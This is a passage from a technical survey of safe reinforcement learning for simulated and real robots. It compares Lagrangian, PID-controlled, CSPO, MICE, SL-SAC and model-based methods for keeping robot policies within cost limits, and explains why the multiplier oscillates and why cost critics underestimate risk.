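| Humanoid, speed limit | 959.8 | 73% | 0.0 |

Doggo could walk under a constraint in the Circle task, where it ran along a circle without crossing the walls on either side and PPO-Lagrangian kept 77% of PPO's return. Its body and the constraint limit were the same as in the Goal task, but the walls stay in place while the hazards in Goal move between episodes. Doggo's remaining difficulty therefore seems to be walking while steering around obstacles it has to detect. On the easier Goal course, CPO's ranking reversed again, and it was the best compliant method. On the crowded course, no constrained method earned more than 0.28, compared with PPO's 42. In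 the Button task at level 1, constrained methods earned at most 2.5% of PPO's return.

The 73% figure understates the humanoid's result, because the humanoid trained with PPO earned its full return by exceeding the speed limit. A humanoid that obeys the limit has to give up some of that reward.

### CRAX and the legged robots of 2026

CRAX, which appeared in June 2026, runs on graphics processors and simulates 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium at its fastest. Tomilin and colleagues could therefore train each algorithm for 500 million steps with ten seeds. They compared seven constrained methods, not including CPO, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, but had the highest reward among the methods that met it in only two. P3O, which increases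 a penalty whenever the cost is too high, had the highest reward among compliant methods in eight combinations but met the limit in only 71%.

Legged robots did well on some of these tasks. In one, a six-legged "spider" had to walk while holding certain feet off the floor. P3O stayed within the cost limit and earned 99% of PPO's return with two feet raised and 80% with three. With four raised, every method that met the limit earned almost nothing, but the task may be impossible, since it is unclear whether the spider can walk on only its two middle feet. Under the lowest ceiling, the humanoid earned 71% of PPO's return with an average cost of 5.4.

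Results on the humanoid's speed task were worse than in Ji and colleagues' Safety-Gymnasium, perhaps because the task was harder. At the highest speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian earned 45% of PPO's return with a cost of 12. FOCOPS earned only 4%, compared with 71% in Safety-Gymnasium. The two benchmarks use different speed limits, episode lengths and code, so these percentages are not directly comparable.

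Most recent successes with legged robots involve limits on the robot's own movements. In *PPO-EAL* (2026), for example, a simulated four-legged ANYmal robot had to keep its joint angles, speeds and torques within bounds. PPO-Lagrangian and the paper's own two methods met all three requirements.

CRAX does not settle whether legged robots can now steer around hazards they must detect at a distance. It has no Doggo, and Tomilin and colleagues used Point for their main tests on the courses with scattered hazards, although the ant, humanoid and spider can also enter them. Point now does well even on the most crowded Goal course, where P3O earned a return of 56.0 with a cost of 23.5. PPO earned a return of only 25.7 with a cost of 192.7, perhaps because the course's solid obstacles also obstruct a robot that ignores them.

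Safety during training has improved less than the final scores suggest. Tomilin and colleagues examined the training records of four constrained methods on the easiest level of the humanoid's speed task. All four finished within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training, and P3O's average cost over the whole run was more than double the limit. The fourth, FOCOPS, stayed within the limit but barely learned to move. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), which trained a real four-legged robot, also states that no constrained method could yet guarantee near-zero violations, especially during learning.

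## Why the multiplier oscillates, and the PID remedy

Some violations during training happen because a Lagrangian method raises its multiplier only after costs have exceeded the limit and lowers it only after they have fallen back under, so the correction is always late. This can be followed by hand with the two-route robot, whose fast route earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 4 and whose slow route earns 6 at no cost, with a cost limit of 1.

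Suppose the multiplier λ changes by 0.1 × (cost − 1) after each round of training, and in each round the robot learns the best policy for the current λ. That policy is the fast route when λ is below 1 and the slow route when it is above. If λ starts at 0.05, the robot takes the fast route for three rounds while λ climbs to 0.95. Then it enters a cycle:

| Round | λ | Route | Reward | Cost | Change in λ |
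|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | fast | 10 | 4 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 1.25 | slow | 6 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 1.15 | slow | 6 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 1.05 | slow | 6 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 8 | 0.95 | fast | 10 | 4 | +0.3 |

Over rounds 4 to 7 the average reward is 7 and the average cost is 1, which is the optimum. But no single round's policy is optimal, because one has four times the permitted cost and the other three earn one point less than the optimal reward. The cycle does no harm if the robot keeps adjusting λ after training, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proposed. But if a developer stops training and installs the latest policy, the robot will always take the same route.

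A smaller step does not stop the oscillation. With a step of 0.01, λ can cycle between 0.995 and 1.025, very close to the right value, but the policy still switches from one route to the other.

### The multiplier as a controller

A neural network changes gradually instead of jumping to the best policy. Suppose the robot takes the fast route with probability p, and each round of training changes p by 0.2 × (1 − λ). (This is a policy-gradient step of size 0.05, because the adjusted reward rises by 4 − 4λ per unit of p.) Suppose also that p starts at 0.45, which gives a cost of 1.8, and λ starts at 1. The cost falls to the limit after about five rounds, but by then λ has risen to 1.28, so the cost keeps falling until it is 0.2. After 22 rounds, the policy is back where it began.

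Stooke and colleagues explained these swings with control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and cruise control. The usual multiplier is a running total of past excess cost, which engineers call integral control. The total grows as long as the cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks only when the cost has fallen back to the limit. The multiplier therefore lags a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, behind the cost. They observed this lag when they trained the four-legged Doggo to press buttons.

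For the two-route robot the derivation takes a few lines. Write p′ for the rate at which p changes, η for the policy's step size and α for the multiplier's. Then

p′ = 4η(1 − λ) and λ′ = α(4p − 1).

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

p″ = −16ηα(p − 1/4).

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction, so p oscillates around 1/4 forever. A larger α only makes the oscillation faster.

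The general version goes back to John Platt and Alan Barr in 1988. Let x be the policy's weights, f the negative of the reward and g the cost minus the limit. If the weights follow the gradient of the Lagrangian at unit speed, then

x″ + A x′ + α g ∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

The matrix A acts as friction and comes from the curvature of the reward and the cost. The two-route robot has no friction because its reward and cost are both linear in p. The earlier robot, which chooses its speed v with reward 10v and cost v², has friction because its cost is curved. At its optimum λ is 5 and A is 10, so its oscillations die out, and for α below 6.25 it approaches the optimum without oscillating. Platt and Barr proved convergence when A is positive definite, meaning that there is friction in every direction, but a neural network is not guaranteed to meet this condition.

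### Adding friction

Stooke and colleagues added a term to the multiplier in proportion to the current excess. For the two-route robot this term is β(4p − 1), so λ′ gains 4βp′ and the equation becomes

p″ = −16ηα(p − 1/4) − 16ηβp′.

The new term opposes motion in either direction, as friction does. In the general equation, it adds β∇g∇gᵀ to A, which increases the friction along the direction in which the cost changes fastest without reducing it in any other direction.

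The following table shows both rules applied to the gradual learner. Both rules use an integral gain of 0.1, and the second adds a proportional gain of 0.5.

| Round | Cost, integral only | λ, integral only | Cost, with proportional term | λ, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 1.08 | 1.80 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 1.28 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
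| 22 | 1.80 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the proportional term, λ rises to 1.48 at once and is nearly back to 1 when the cost falls below the limit. The robot settles at p = 1/4, so its last policy is optimal. This works only because the robot learns gradually. If it jumped to the best route each round, no rule for setting λ could produce the right policy, because the routes tie at λ = 1.

The derivative term reacts to how fast the cost is changing. For the two-route robot, it multiplies p″ by a number above 1, like a heavier weight on the spring, so the swings become slower but do not die out. Where the cost curves, the term also adds a force that depends on the speed and the curvature. Stooke and colleagues say this lets the term act predictively but may make it unstable.

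### The PID update

Engineers call the combination PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative. At each update the algorithm measures the average episode cost J_C and computes

1. the excess, Δ = J_C − d;
2. the recent increase, ∂ = max(0, J_C − previous J_C);
3. the running total, I = max(0, I + Δ);
4. the multiplier, λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

The user chooses the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D, and setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the standard method. The increase in step 2 cannot be negative, so the derivative term resists rising costs but not falling ones. The integral term is necessary because the other two go to zero once the cost is steady at the limit, where the robot still needs a positive λ.

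Suppose the limit is 25, the cost has just risen from 30 to 40, and the running total of excess cost was 100 before this update. With proportional, integral and derivative gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1, λ is 1.5 + 1.15 + 1 = 3.65. If the cost then drops to 20, the derivative term is zero and λ falls to −0.5 + 1.1 = 0.6. With the integral term alone, λ would have fallen only from 1.15 to 1.10. Because cost measurements are noisy, Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms and compared the cost with its value 15 updates earlier instead of its previous value.

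A multiplier that moves this quickly can destabilize the policy update. At λ = 99, the cost gradient would count 99 times as much as the reward gradient, and the combined step could be very large. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the combined gradient by 1 + λ, which in this case gives the reward a weight of 1% and the cost 99%. They also train separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic for the adjusted reward would be out of date whenever λ changed.

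Another optional rescaling deals with units. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the best policy stays the same, but the right λ becomes ten times as large and all the gains must grow with it. Stooke and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, so that λ = 1 always gives reward and cost equal influence. They tested this with the point robot on the easier Goal course, multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. The three learning curves differed dramatically without the gradient rescaling but nearly coincided when it was used.

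### Results on Doggo, Point and Car

On Doggo's Button task, with a cost limit of 200, the standard method's cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training. PID control damped the oscillations and kept the cost within the limit. In the same task, adding a proportional gain of 1 to an integral gain of 0.01 removed the oscillations at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200.

To compare settings, Stooke and colleagues added up how far the average cost exceeded the limit at each training update, counting updates within the limit as zero. With a limit of 200, average costs of 230, 190 and 210 would give a total of 40.

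Stooke et al. (2020) varied the integral gain K_I over several orders of magnitude in four tasks, with four runs per setting: Goal level 1 for Point, Button level 1 for Car, and Goal level 2 and Button level 1 for Doggo. Adding a proportional gain of 0.25 or 1 reduced the total constraint violation in every task for all values of K_I below 0.1, so K_I can be chosen much less carefully. On Doggo's Goal task, with a limit of 50, the proportional term reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise when K_I was above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high when K_I was below 0.1.

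Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations but reduced reward. On Doggo's Button task with K_I at 0.1, the multiplier swung between its extremes during the first 500 updates, so the robot kept switching between learning the task and learning to avoid hazards. With K_I at 0.001 and a proportional term, the multiplier was steady enough for the robot to learn the task at every update.

The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. In another test, the researchers raised Point's cost limit from 10 to 35 after five million steps, and the derivative term made the cost rise towards the new limit more gradually. This would give someone monitoring a real machine more time to step in.

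The comparison between control rules is fair because the standard method used the same network and the same division by 1 + λ. The limits were loose, so the comparison is weaker evidence of how safe Doggo can be.

### Which policy the proofs are about

Lagrangian methods have convergence proofs, but many of them concern a policy that practitioners don't deploy. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain that the usual guarantee covers a mixture policy, which is drawn at random from the policies of all rounds, as in the game of Zahavy and colleagues. The constraint limit therefore holds only on average over the draw. In the two-route cycle, a robot that drew a new policy for each delivery would behave optimally. But if a company drew one policy for each of 100 robots and kept it, about 25 of them would take the fast route every time.

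Other proofs require the multiplier to change much more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may then break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. A slow multiplier also does not guarantee a good final policy, as the cycle with a step of 0.01 showed.

A last-iterate guarantee covers the final policy itself. Most methods that have one add a small bonus, τ times the policy's entropy, to the reward. Entropy measures how random the choice of action is, so the bonus breaks the tie between routes in favour of mixing them. The two-route robot's best response is then

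p = 1 / (1 + exp(4(λ − 1)/τ)),

which falls smoothly as λ rises. With τ = 0.5, the standard update with a step of 0.1 settles at λ ≈ 1.14 and p = 1/4, even if the robot learns the best response in every round. With τ = 0.05 the response is ten times as steep, and the update oscillates again unless its step is below about 0.033. A large τ is no answer in bigger problems, where the bonus would also pay the robot for pointless randomness. The theory therefore needs a small τ and very small steps. In one theorem of Lu and colleagues, the multiplier's step for a single constraint is τ(1 − γ)³, which is 10⁻⁷ for τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

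*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gave what it describes as the first last-iterate convergence result with an explicit rate for algorithms that update the policy and the multiplier simultaneously. One of its two methods regularises the policy with an entropy bonus and the multiplier with a quadratic penalty, and needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates to reduce the error to ε. The other uses optimistic gradients, which use the previous step to predict the next, and needs only about ln(1/ε) updates, but its rate depends on constants that may have no upper bound. Lu and colleagues list both results as limited to a single constraint and needing a coverage assumption, under which an episode may start in any state. A warehouse robot that always starts from its dock does not satisfy this assumption.

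Müller and colleagues removed that assumption in 2024 for tasks of a fixed length, at a rate of 1/ε¹⁰. In October 2026 Lu and colleagues removed it for the discounted problem with any number of constraints. Their method makes one policy update for each multiplier update and needs about 1/ε⁵ updates, or 1/ε^3.5 if it first solves the problem for the initial multiplier accurately. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 3,200 times as many updates at 1/ε^3.5 and a million times as many at 1/ε⁶. Solving the policy problem accurately before every multiplier update improves the rate to 1/ε². In a test with two actions and a constraint, much like the two routes, an older Lagrangian method kept oscillating while theirs converged.

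These theorems still assume that a strictly feasible policy exists, and the main ones also assume exact values for every action. They cover tabular policies and simple policies built on fixed features, but not neural networks. They allow a constraint violation of order ε at the end of training and don't address safety during training.

### CSPO's correction

*CSPO*, from June 2026, keeps the standard multiplier but adds a correction whenever the predicted cost is over the limit. The size of the correction depends on how steeply the cost changes with the policy's weights. If the excess is g and the cost gradient has length ‖∇g‖, the nearest point on the boundary is about g/‖∇g‖ away. CSPO aims to remove a fraction α of the excess, so the correction uses the effective multiplier

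λ + αg/‖∇g‖².

For example, with an excess of 10 and α = 0.3, the intended step is 1.5 where the gradient has length 2, and 6 where it has length 0.5. An ordinary multiplier instead produces a larger step where the gradient is longer, even though the boundary is closer there. The added term is in effect a proportional control that acts only above the limit and whose gain adjusts automatically. Because it is zero for every feasible policy, it does not change the original problem's solutions.

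The paper compares recovery times on nine tasks with five seeds each. Each training run lasted 500 epochs of 20,000 steps. The table shows the average number of epochs needed to get back under the limit, followed by the number of violations.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 7.1 / 112 | 6.5 / 144 | 3.1 / 66 |
| Car, Button | 11.8 / 214 | 12.3 / 108 | 4.5 / 116 |
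| Ant | 14.0 / 122 | 8.9 / 135 | 5.2 / 123 |
| Humanoid | 9.7 / 140 | 6.5 / 124 | 4.9 / 101 |
| Hopper | 20.7 / 83 | 9.5 / 114 | 2.3 / 13 |

CSPO recovered faster than the other two methods on all nine tasks. PID recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on seven, but it had more violations on seven, so its damping seems to have shortened the violations without making them rarer. PID also had very low returns in the navigation tasks, with 6.4 on Point's Goal task compared with 21.8 for PPO-Lagrangian and 23.8 for CSPO. On HalfCheetah, however, PID achieved a return of about 2,800 within the limit, while CSPO achieved about 2,000.

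CSPO still needs some tuning. Its α was 0.85 for the walking and swimming robots and 0.3 for navigation, and a version that adjusted α automatically did not consistently earn more reward. Starting the multiplier at 0.1 made the robot too cautious, while starting values from 0.001 to 0.05 gave similar final results. PPO-Lagrangian was more sensitive to both the starting value and the step size. The correction also relies on the estimated cost gradient, which is expected to be noisy when costs are sparse or jump suddenly.

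### Tuning the controller

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of update rule matters. They trained the point robot on four tasks with 25 fixed multipliers per task, using ten seeds, and then with the standard update. The best fixed multiplier differed from task to task. The standard update matched the best fixed multiplier on Circle and Goal and achieved higher reward on Button and Push. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the multiplier starting near zero, which lets the robot pursue reward first and reduce its costs later.

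They also compared the standard update with a proportional-integral one over six seeds. The table shows the share of training steps with violations after the robot first reached the limit of 25, and the robot's best return.

| Task | Standard update | Proportional-integral update |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% / 47.0 | 17.3% / 47.8 |
| Goal | 47.3% / 18.8 | never reached the limit |
| Button | 24.4% / 5.2 | 26.6% / 4.2 |
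| Push | 20.8% / 3.0 | 2.2% / 3.6 |

Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control shifts the stability problem to the choice of gains instead of solving it. Their evidence is limited because they tried only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001. When the cost exceeds its limit by 25, the proportional term adds 0.0025 to the multiplier, and the integral term grows by 0.0025 per epoch, or 1.25 in 500 epochs. The fixed multipliers they tried on Goal went up to 7.5, so the controller may have been too slow. Stooke and colleagues had used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, although with costs scaled down by a factor of ten. The result does show that users cannot expect one set of gains to work across tasks.

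Two papers from 2026 propose ways to reduce this tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the robot's current cost and tightens smoothly. If a robot began with a steady cost of 105 and its final limit were 25, the target would pass through about 84 and 41 on its way down. The controller also estimates disturbances, such as shifts in the policy, and cancels them. Zhang and colleagues report up to 74% fewer violations and up to 89% smaller ones. With the target fixed at the limit, however, their formula reduces to PID with the gains written differently, so the moving target is the main structural change. They also derive a minimum value for one gain, but it depends on how strongly the disturbances vary with the cost and its rate of change, which a user would not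 know in advance for a neural network.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the multiplier's step size. For a fixed policy, the optimal multiplier is zero when the cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value when the cost is above it. The method smooths this jump with a quadratic term and the variance of the cost, then finds the resulting multiplier by direct search.

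Spoor and colleagues also question whether damping should be the priority, since Lagrangian methods are guaranteed to meet the limit only in the long run. A developer could save policies throughout training and deploy the best one that complied. This is reasonable in a simulator, but it depends on knowing each policy's true cost. If a developer picks from hundreds of saved policies after a few test episodes each, the chosen policy may have complied only by luck.

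## Estimating rare costs from limited experience

A policy's true cost is hard to estimate from a few test episodes because accidents are rare and tend to come in bursts. The same problem arises during training, since every update relies on a cost estimate from a limited number of episodes.

Rewards are easier to learn from than costs. In Safety Gym, a robot gains or loses a little reward on almost every step, but a policy at the cost limit of 25 incurs no cost on 97.5% of steps, and that share grows as the policy becomes safer. Cost estimates also have to be more accurate. If a reward critic overestimates the value of every state by 10, it still ranks the actions correctly, so the policy can improve as before. But if a policy's true cost is 30 and the estimate is 20, the policy looks feasible even though it exceeds the limit of 25.

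### The error in an average of 30 episodes

For the point robot and the car, Ray and colleagues measured the cost from batches of 30 episodes. If the robot's true average cost were 25 and its unsafe steps occurred independently, the cost of an episode would have a standard deviation of about 5, and the average of 30 episodes would have a standard error of 0.9.

But a robot that drives into a danger area usually stays there for a while. Suppose each crossing lasts 50 steps and the number of crossings per episode follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events, with a mean of 0.5. The average cost per episode is still 25, but the standard deviation is 50 × √0.5, or about 35. For a batch of 30 episodes, the standard error is 35/√30, or about 6.5, so roughly 95% of batches would give an average between 12 and 38. A Lagrangian method would keep raising and lowering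 its multiplier in response, even if the policy never changed. Reducing the margin of error to 1 would take about 4,800 episodes per estimate, and these robots trained for only 10,000 episodes.

A safer policy provides even fewer examples. If the robot crossed a danger area once in 20 episodes, its average cost would be 2.5, and 22% of batches would contain no crossing, leaving the cost critic with only zeros to learn from.

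Aiming below the limit, as Lim and Yoo did with CPO, leaves a margin for random errors like these, but the margin may be too small if the estimates are also biased.

### Why cost critics predict too little

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) attribute many constraint violations during training to cost critics that underestimate future costs. This bias can arise even if the critic's errors average zero. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. An algorithm minimizing cost picks the action with the lower estimate. That estimate has a 75% chance of being 8 and a 25% chance of being 12, so it averages 9, which is below the true cost of 10.

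In Q-learning, the training target for each state includes the lowest cost estimate for the next state, so underestimates pass back from state to state. If each step added an error of 1, the total could reach about 100 with γ = 0.99. Unconstrained methods are biased toward overestimates instead, because they pick the action with the highest estimated reward.

To check for the bias, Gao and colleagues trained robots with CPO and with the PID Lagrangian method. On several tasks, the critics' predictions were consistently and significantly lower than the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes.

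Their explanation fits Q-learning better than it fits these two methods, whose critics learn from the costs the current policy incurs and don't take the lowest estimate. Some of the bias may therefore have another cause. For example, a network whose predictions start near zero could underestimate rare costs for a long time.

### A memory of unsafe states

The method that Gao and colleagues propose, MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), adds an extra cost to states that resemble past unsafe ones. In each round of training, it

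1. stores the states in which the latest policy incurred a cost, compressed by a random projection that roughly preserves the distances between them;
2. finds the ten stored states closest to each state the robot visits;
3. turns these distances into an "intrinsic cost" c_I;
4. trains the cost critic on C + βc_I instead of the ordinary cost C.

The intrinsic cost is

c_I = √( Σ ξ / (l² + ξ) ),

where l is the distance to a stored state, ξ is 0.001 and the sum runs over the ten neighbours. Before rescaling, a state identical to all ten has an intrinsic cost of 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 from each, the cost is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is only 0.1. A robot approaching a hazard therefore starts to pay before it gets there. The cost shaping of 2017 had the same effect, but it used a trained predictor of danger instead of a memory.

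The weight β keeps the correction from going too far. MICE compares the critic's predictions with the discounted costs recorded under the current policy and raises β if the predictions are too low or lowers it if they are too high. It also multiplies the result by γⁿ at the nth update. With γ = 0.99, this factor is below 1% after 500 updates, so the intrinsic cost fades. Gao and colleagues use this decay to prove that the critic converges to the correct values in finite problems if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The drawback is that the correction is weakest late in training, when a nearly safe policy provides the fewest examples of danger.

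They also derive a worst-case limit on violations, which is CPO's bound minus the expected total of the added cost. CPO's bound allowed an excess of about 140 in the earlier example, so the experiments are again better evidence than this limit.

Gao and colleagues built one version of MICE on CPO and another on the PID Lagrangian method. They tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four tasks with speed limits, using six seeds, ten million steps and a cost limit of 25. MICE reduced violations on the navigation tasks and earned about as much reward as the other methods, or more. On the speed tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. They published learning curves but no table of final averages, so the exact size of the improvement is hard to determine.

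The curves suggest that the memory matters. When Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, the robot earned less reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A constant is the same in every state, so the robot can't use it to identify the dangerous ones. The researchers also trained two cost critics and used the higher prediction, a technique adapted from unconstrained learning. This reduced the bias but did not remove it, while the bias in MICE approached zero.

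MICE can only store accidents that have already happened. Gao and colleagues suggest filling its memory from existing records in fields such as driving, where collecting unsafe states would be too costly.

### Constraining the costly tail

An algorithm can limit the average cost of the worst episodes instead of correcting its estimate of the overall average. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) does this with the off-policy method SL-SAC. The method's cost critic predicts quantiles of the future cost, such as the level the cost stays below nine times out of ten. The multiplier applies to the average of the upper quantiles.

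The robot whose crossings each cost 50 would have to halve its overall average cost to 12.5 to keep the average over the worst half of its episodes at 25. The tail limit therefore acts as a safety margin, which is wider when costs vary more. Keswani and colleagues compared this limit with one on the plain average in one test. With the plain limit, the cost often hovered around the limit or exceeded it. Limiting the tail reduced the cost while rewards stayed competitive.

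SL-SAC adjusts its multiplier using the actual costs of recent episodes. WCSAC, an earlier method with a similar critic, used the critic's predictions instead, so a critic that underestimated costs would also keep the multiplier too low. PPO-Lagrangian already avoided this problem by using actual costs. In all three methods, the critic still determines which actions the policy learns to avoid.

"Langevin" refers to random noise that SL-SAC adds when it updates its reward critics, which keeps them from all converging on the same answer. Adding the same noise to the cost critic made its tail estimates inaccurate and caused violations.

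Tail averages are also harder to estimate than plain averages because they use fewer episodes, such as only three for the worst tenth of 30. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in the predicted tail average is at most δ/√ε, where δ is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the quantiles and ε is the share of outcomes in the tail. If the typical error is 2, the error for the worst tenth could be as large as 6.3.

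SL-SAC was compared with five other off-policy methods on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds and a cost limit of 25. Its average cost was within the limit on all ten tasks and was the lowest or tied for lowest on seven, including all six speed tasks. It did less well at navigation. On the point robot's Goal task, its cost was 16.9, compared with 3.2 for WCSAC.

Among the methods that satisfied the constraint, however, SL-SAC earned the highest reward on only four tasks, all with speed limits. The cost differences are also uncertain. On the hopper, SL-SAC's cost was 12.5 and WCSAC's was 15.4, but the standard errors were 23 and 38.

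Keswani and colleagues also tested the methods in a driving simulator with random traffic and a cost limit of 0.1 per episode. SL-SAC had a lower cost than the other methods, but none of the methods met the limit.

### Practising in a learned model

SL-SAC keeps a replay buffer, so it can learn from the same accident many times. Ray and colleagues considered this kind of memory, along with learned models, especially promising because methods with neither must keep having accidents.

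A learned model can replace some of the real accidents with simulated ones. The robot first acts in the real world, and a neural network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. The algorithm then runs the policy inside the model for a number of steps, starting from recorded states, and trains the policy and the critics on the simulated results. The robot can hit a wall thousands of times in simulation without damage, but the model needs some real data to predict what happens near walls.

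Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, combined such a model with CPO. They proved that a new policy's real cost is at most the predicted cost plus

4δε / (1 − γ), with ε = ε_π ε_m + (ε_π² + 2ε_π ε_m) γ / (1 − γ).

Here ε_π measures how much the policy has changed, ε_m measures the model's error, and δ is the largest one-step error in the cost critic's predictions. With γ = 0.99, δ = 1 and ε_π = 0.01, the extra term is about 4 if the model is perfect. It rises to 12 if ε_m is 0.01 and to 84 if ε_m is 0.1. If the policy does not change, the term is zero no matter how inaccurate the model is, because the algorithm has measured the current policy's cost in the real world.

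As with CPO, the bound is too strict to enforce directly. Zanger and colleagues instead trained several networks and estimated the model's error from how much their predictions disagreed. Their algorithm ends an imagined run when the accumulated disagreement gets too large, and it mixes in more real data when the average disagreement is high. This estimate can miss errors, since networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. To avoid a further source of error, the algorithm calculates the cost from the predicted state with a known formula instead of learning to predict the cost.

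The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer real steps than model-free methods to reach the same performance. The table shows the total cost, in thousands, that robots incurred before learning a policy that met the constraint and earned a set reward.

| Task | Model-based method | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, keeping away from walls | 18 | 527 | 422 | 385 |
| HalfCheetah, behind a moving obstacle | 58 | 100 | 515 | 223 |
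| Ant, Circle | 107 | 2,395 | 1,548 | 1,576 |

The total cost fell because training was much shorter, not because the robot was safer at each step, so the cost rate would not show the benefit. The model-based method kept to the limit slightly less consistently during training than the other safe methods did. Zanger and colleagues attribute this to poor advantage estimates early on.

These results come from four seeds for the new method and only two for the others. The method performed poorly in early tests on Safety Gym. Zanger and colleagues attribute this to the robot's incomplete view of its surroundings and to strong correlations between the numbers in its state, which their networks could not represent.

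### World models

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses a model that works better when its view is incomplete. This kind of network, called a world model, compresses camera images into a short internal description, carries information forward from earlier images, and predicts the next description along with the reward and the cost.

One version of SafeDreamer plans before every action. It

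1. samples many sequences of actions and runs each through the world model;
2. scales up each sequence's predicted cost to the length of a full episode and compares it with the limit;
3. selects the sequences with the highest reward among those within the limit, or those with the lowest cost if too few comply;
4. samples new sequences similar to the best ones, repeats the process several times, and carries out only the first action of the result.

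With this scaling, even one unsafe step in a 15-step plan becomes a cost of about 67 per 1,000 steps, so a limit of 25 would rule out the plan.

Planning at every step is slow, so another version instead uses a Lagrangian method to train a policy on imagined runs of 15 steps. After two million real steps on five tasks with camera input, its cost was 94.3% lower than that of LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, and its reward was similar. On the point robot's easier Goal and Push tasks, SafeDreamer earned as much reward as an unconstrained world-model agent, with almost no cost. These results are much better than those of the 2019 methods and took a fifth of the training steps. The advantage probably comes from the camera images. Most steps have no cost, but their images can still show where the hazards are and how they move, so the model learns from safe steps too.

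However, the constraint now applies to a predicted cost. If the model missed a tenth of the unsafe steps, a policy with a predicted cost of 25 would have a true cost of about 28. The gap could grow during training, because the policy learns to choose actions with high reward and low predicted cost, including dangerous ones that the model wrongly predicts to be safe. Gao and colleagues describe a similar bias in cost critics.

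Huang and colleagues say that model errors kept Safe SLAC, another earlier method, from reducing its cost below a certain level. SafeDreamer's cost depended heavily on the size of the model's internal description and on how it learned to reconstruct images. One planning version of SafeDreamer sets the multiplier from the costs of real episodes, which gives some protection against model errors, but the version with the 94.3% reduction uses predicted costs for both the policy and the multiplier.

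*VLM-SAFE* (2025) uses a world model to train a driving policy. The model learns from a fixed set of recorded drives, then generates imagined drives with safety estimates for the policy to train on. This avoids new accidents during training, but it also means the model can't be corrected with data from the policy's own driving.

### Satisfying the limit in every plausible model

A safer approach is to require the policy to meet the cost limit under many possible models instead of only the most likely one. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw a set of models of the robot's dynamics and narrow it down as data arrive. Each new policy must keep its expected cost below a tightened limit in all of the models. To learn something new, it must also visit states where the models are uncertain, and do so often enough. Exploration ends when no safe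 policy can still do this.

If the models are Gaussian processes, a standard statistical tool for learning unknown functions, the method keeps every policy within the real limit with high probability, including during training. The proof needs at least one sampled model to be within a distance ζ of the real dynamics, and it lowers the limit by

ζ √n T² C / σ,

where n is the number of state variables, T is the length of an episode, C is the largest cost per step and σ is the size of the random noise in the dynamics. For ten state variables, 1,000 steps, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, lowering the limit by only 5 would require ζ to be about 0.00000016. The number of samples that guarantees such a close match also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number can be large, but they found that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

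The method stayed within the limit throughout training and came close to the best possible reward on two simple simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. A version that applied the constraint only to the average model broke the limit on both tasks.

They also trained a real remote-controlled car to drive around a stack of tyres, using neural networks in place of Gaussian processes. The car received 45 numbers as input and chose an action 60 times a second, and its cost was the energy it lost in collisions. Over three runs, it improved on its initial policy and remained safe throughout, while a version that used only the average of the cost critics had higher costs. The Gaussian-process guarantee does not cover the networks, and the car began with a policy trained on recorded real drives. The theory similarly requires at least one policy that is safe, with some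 margin, under every model that the initial knowledge allows.

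## Tasks in which no violation is allowed

A policy that meets its cost limit on average can still cause serious accidents. The best policy for the two-route robot meets its limit of 1, but on a quarter of its deliveries the expected cost is 4. A manager may accept this if a unit of cost represents a scratched shelf, but not if it represents an injured worker.

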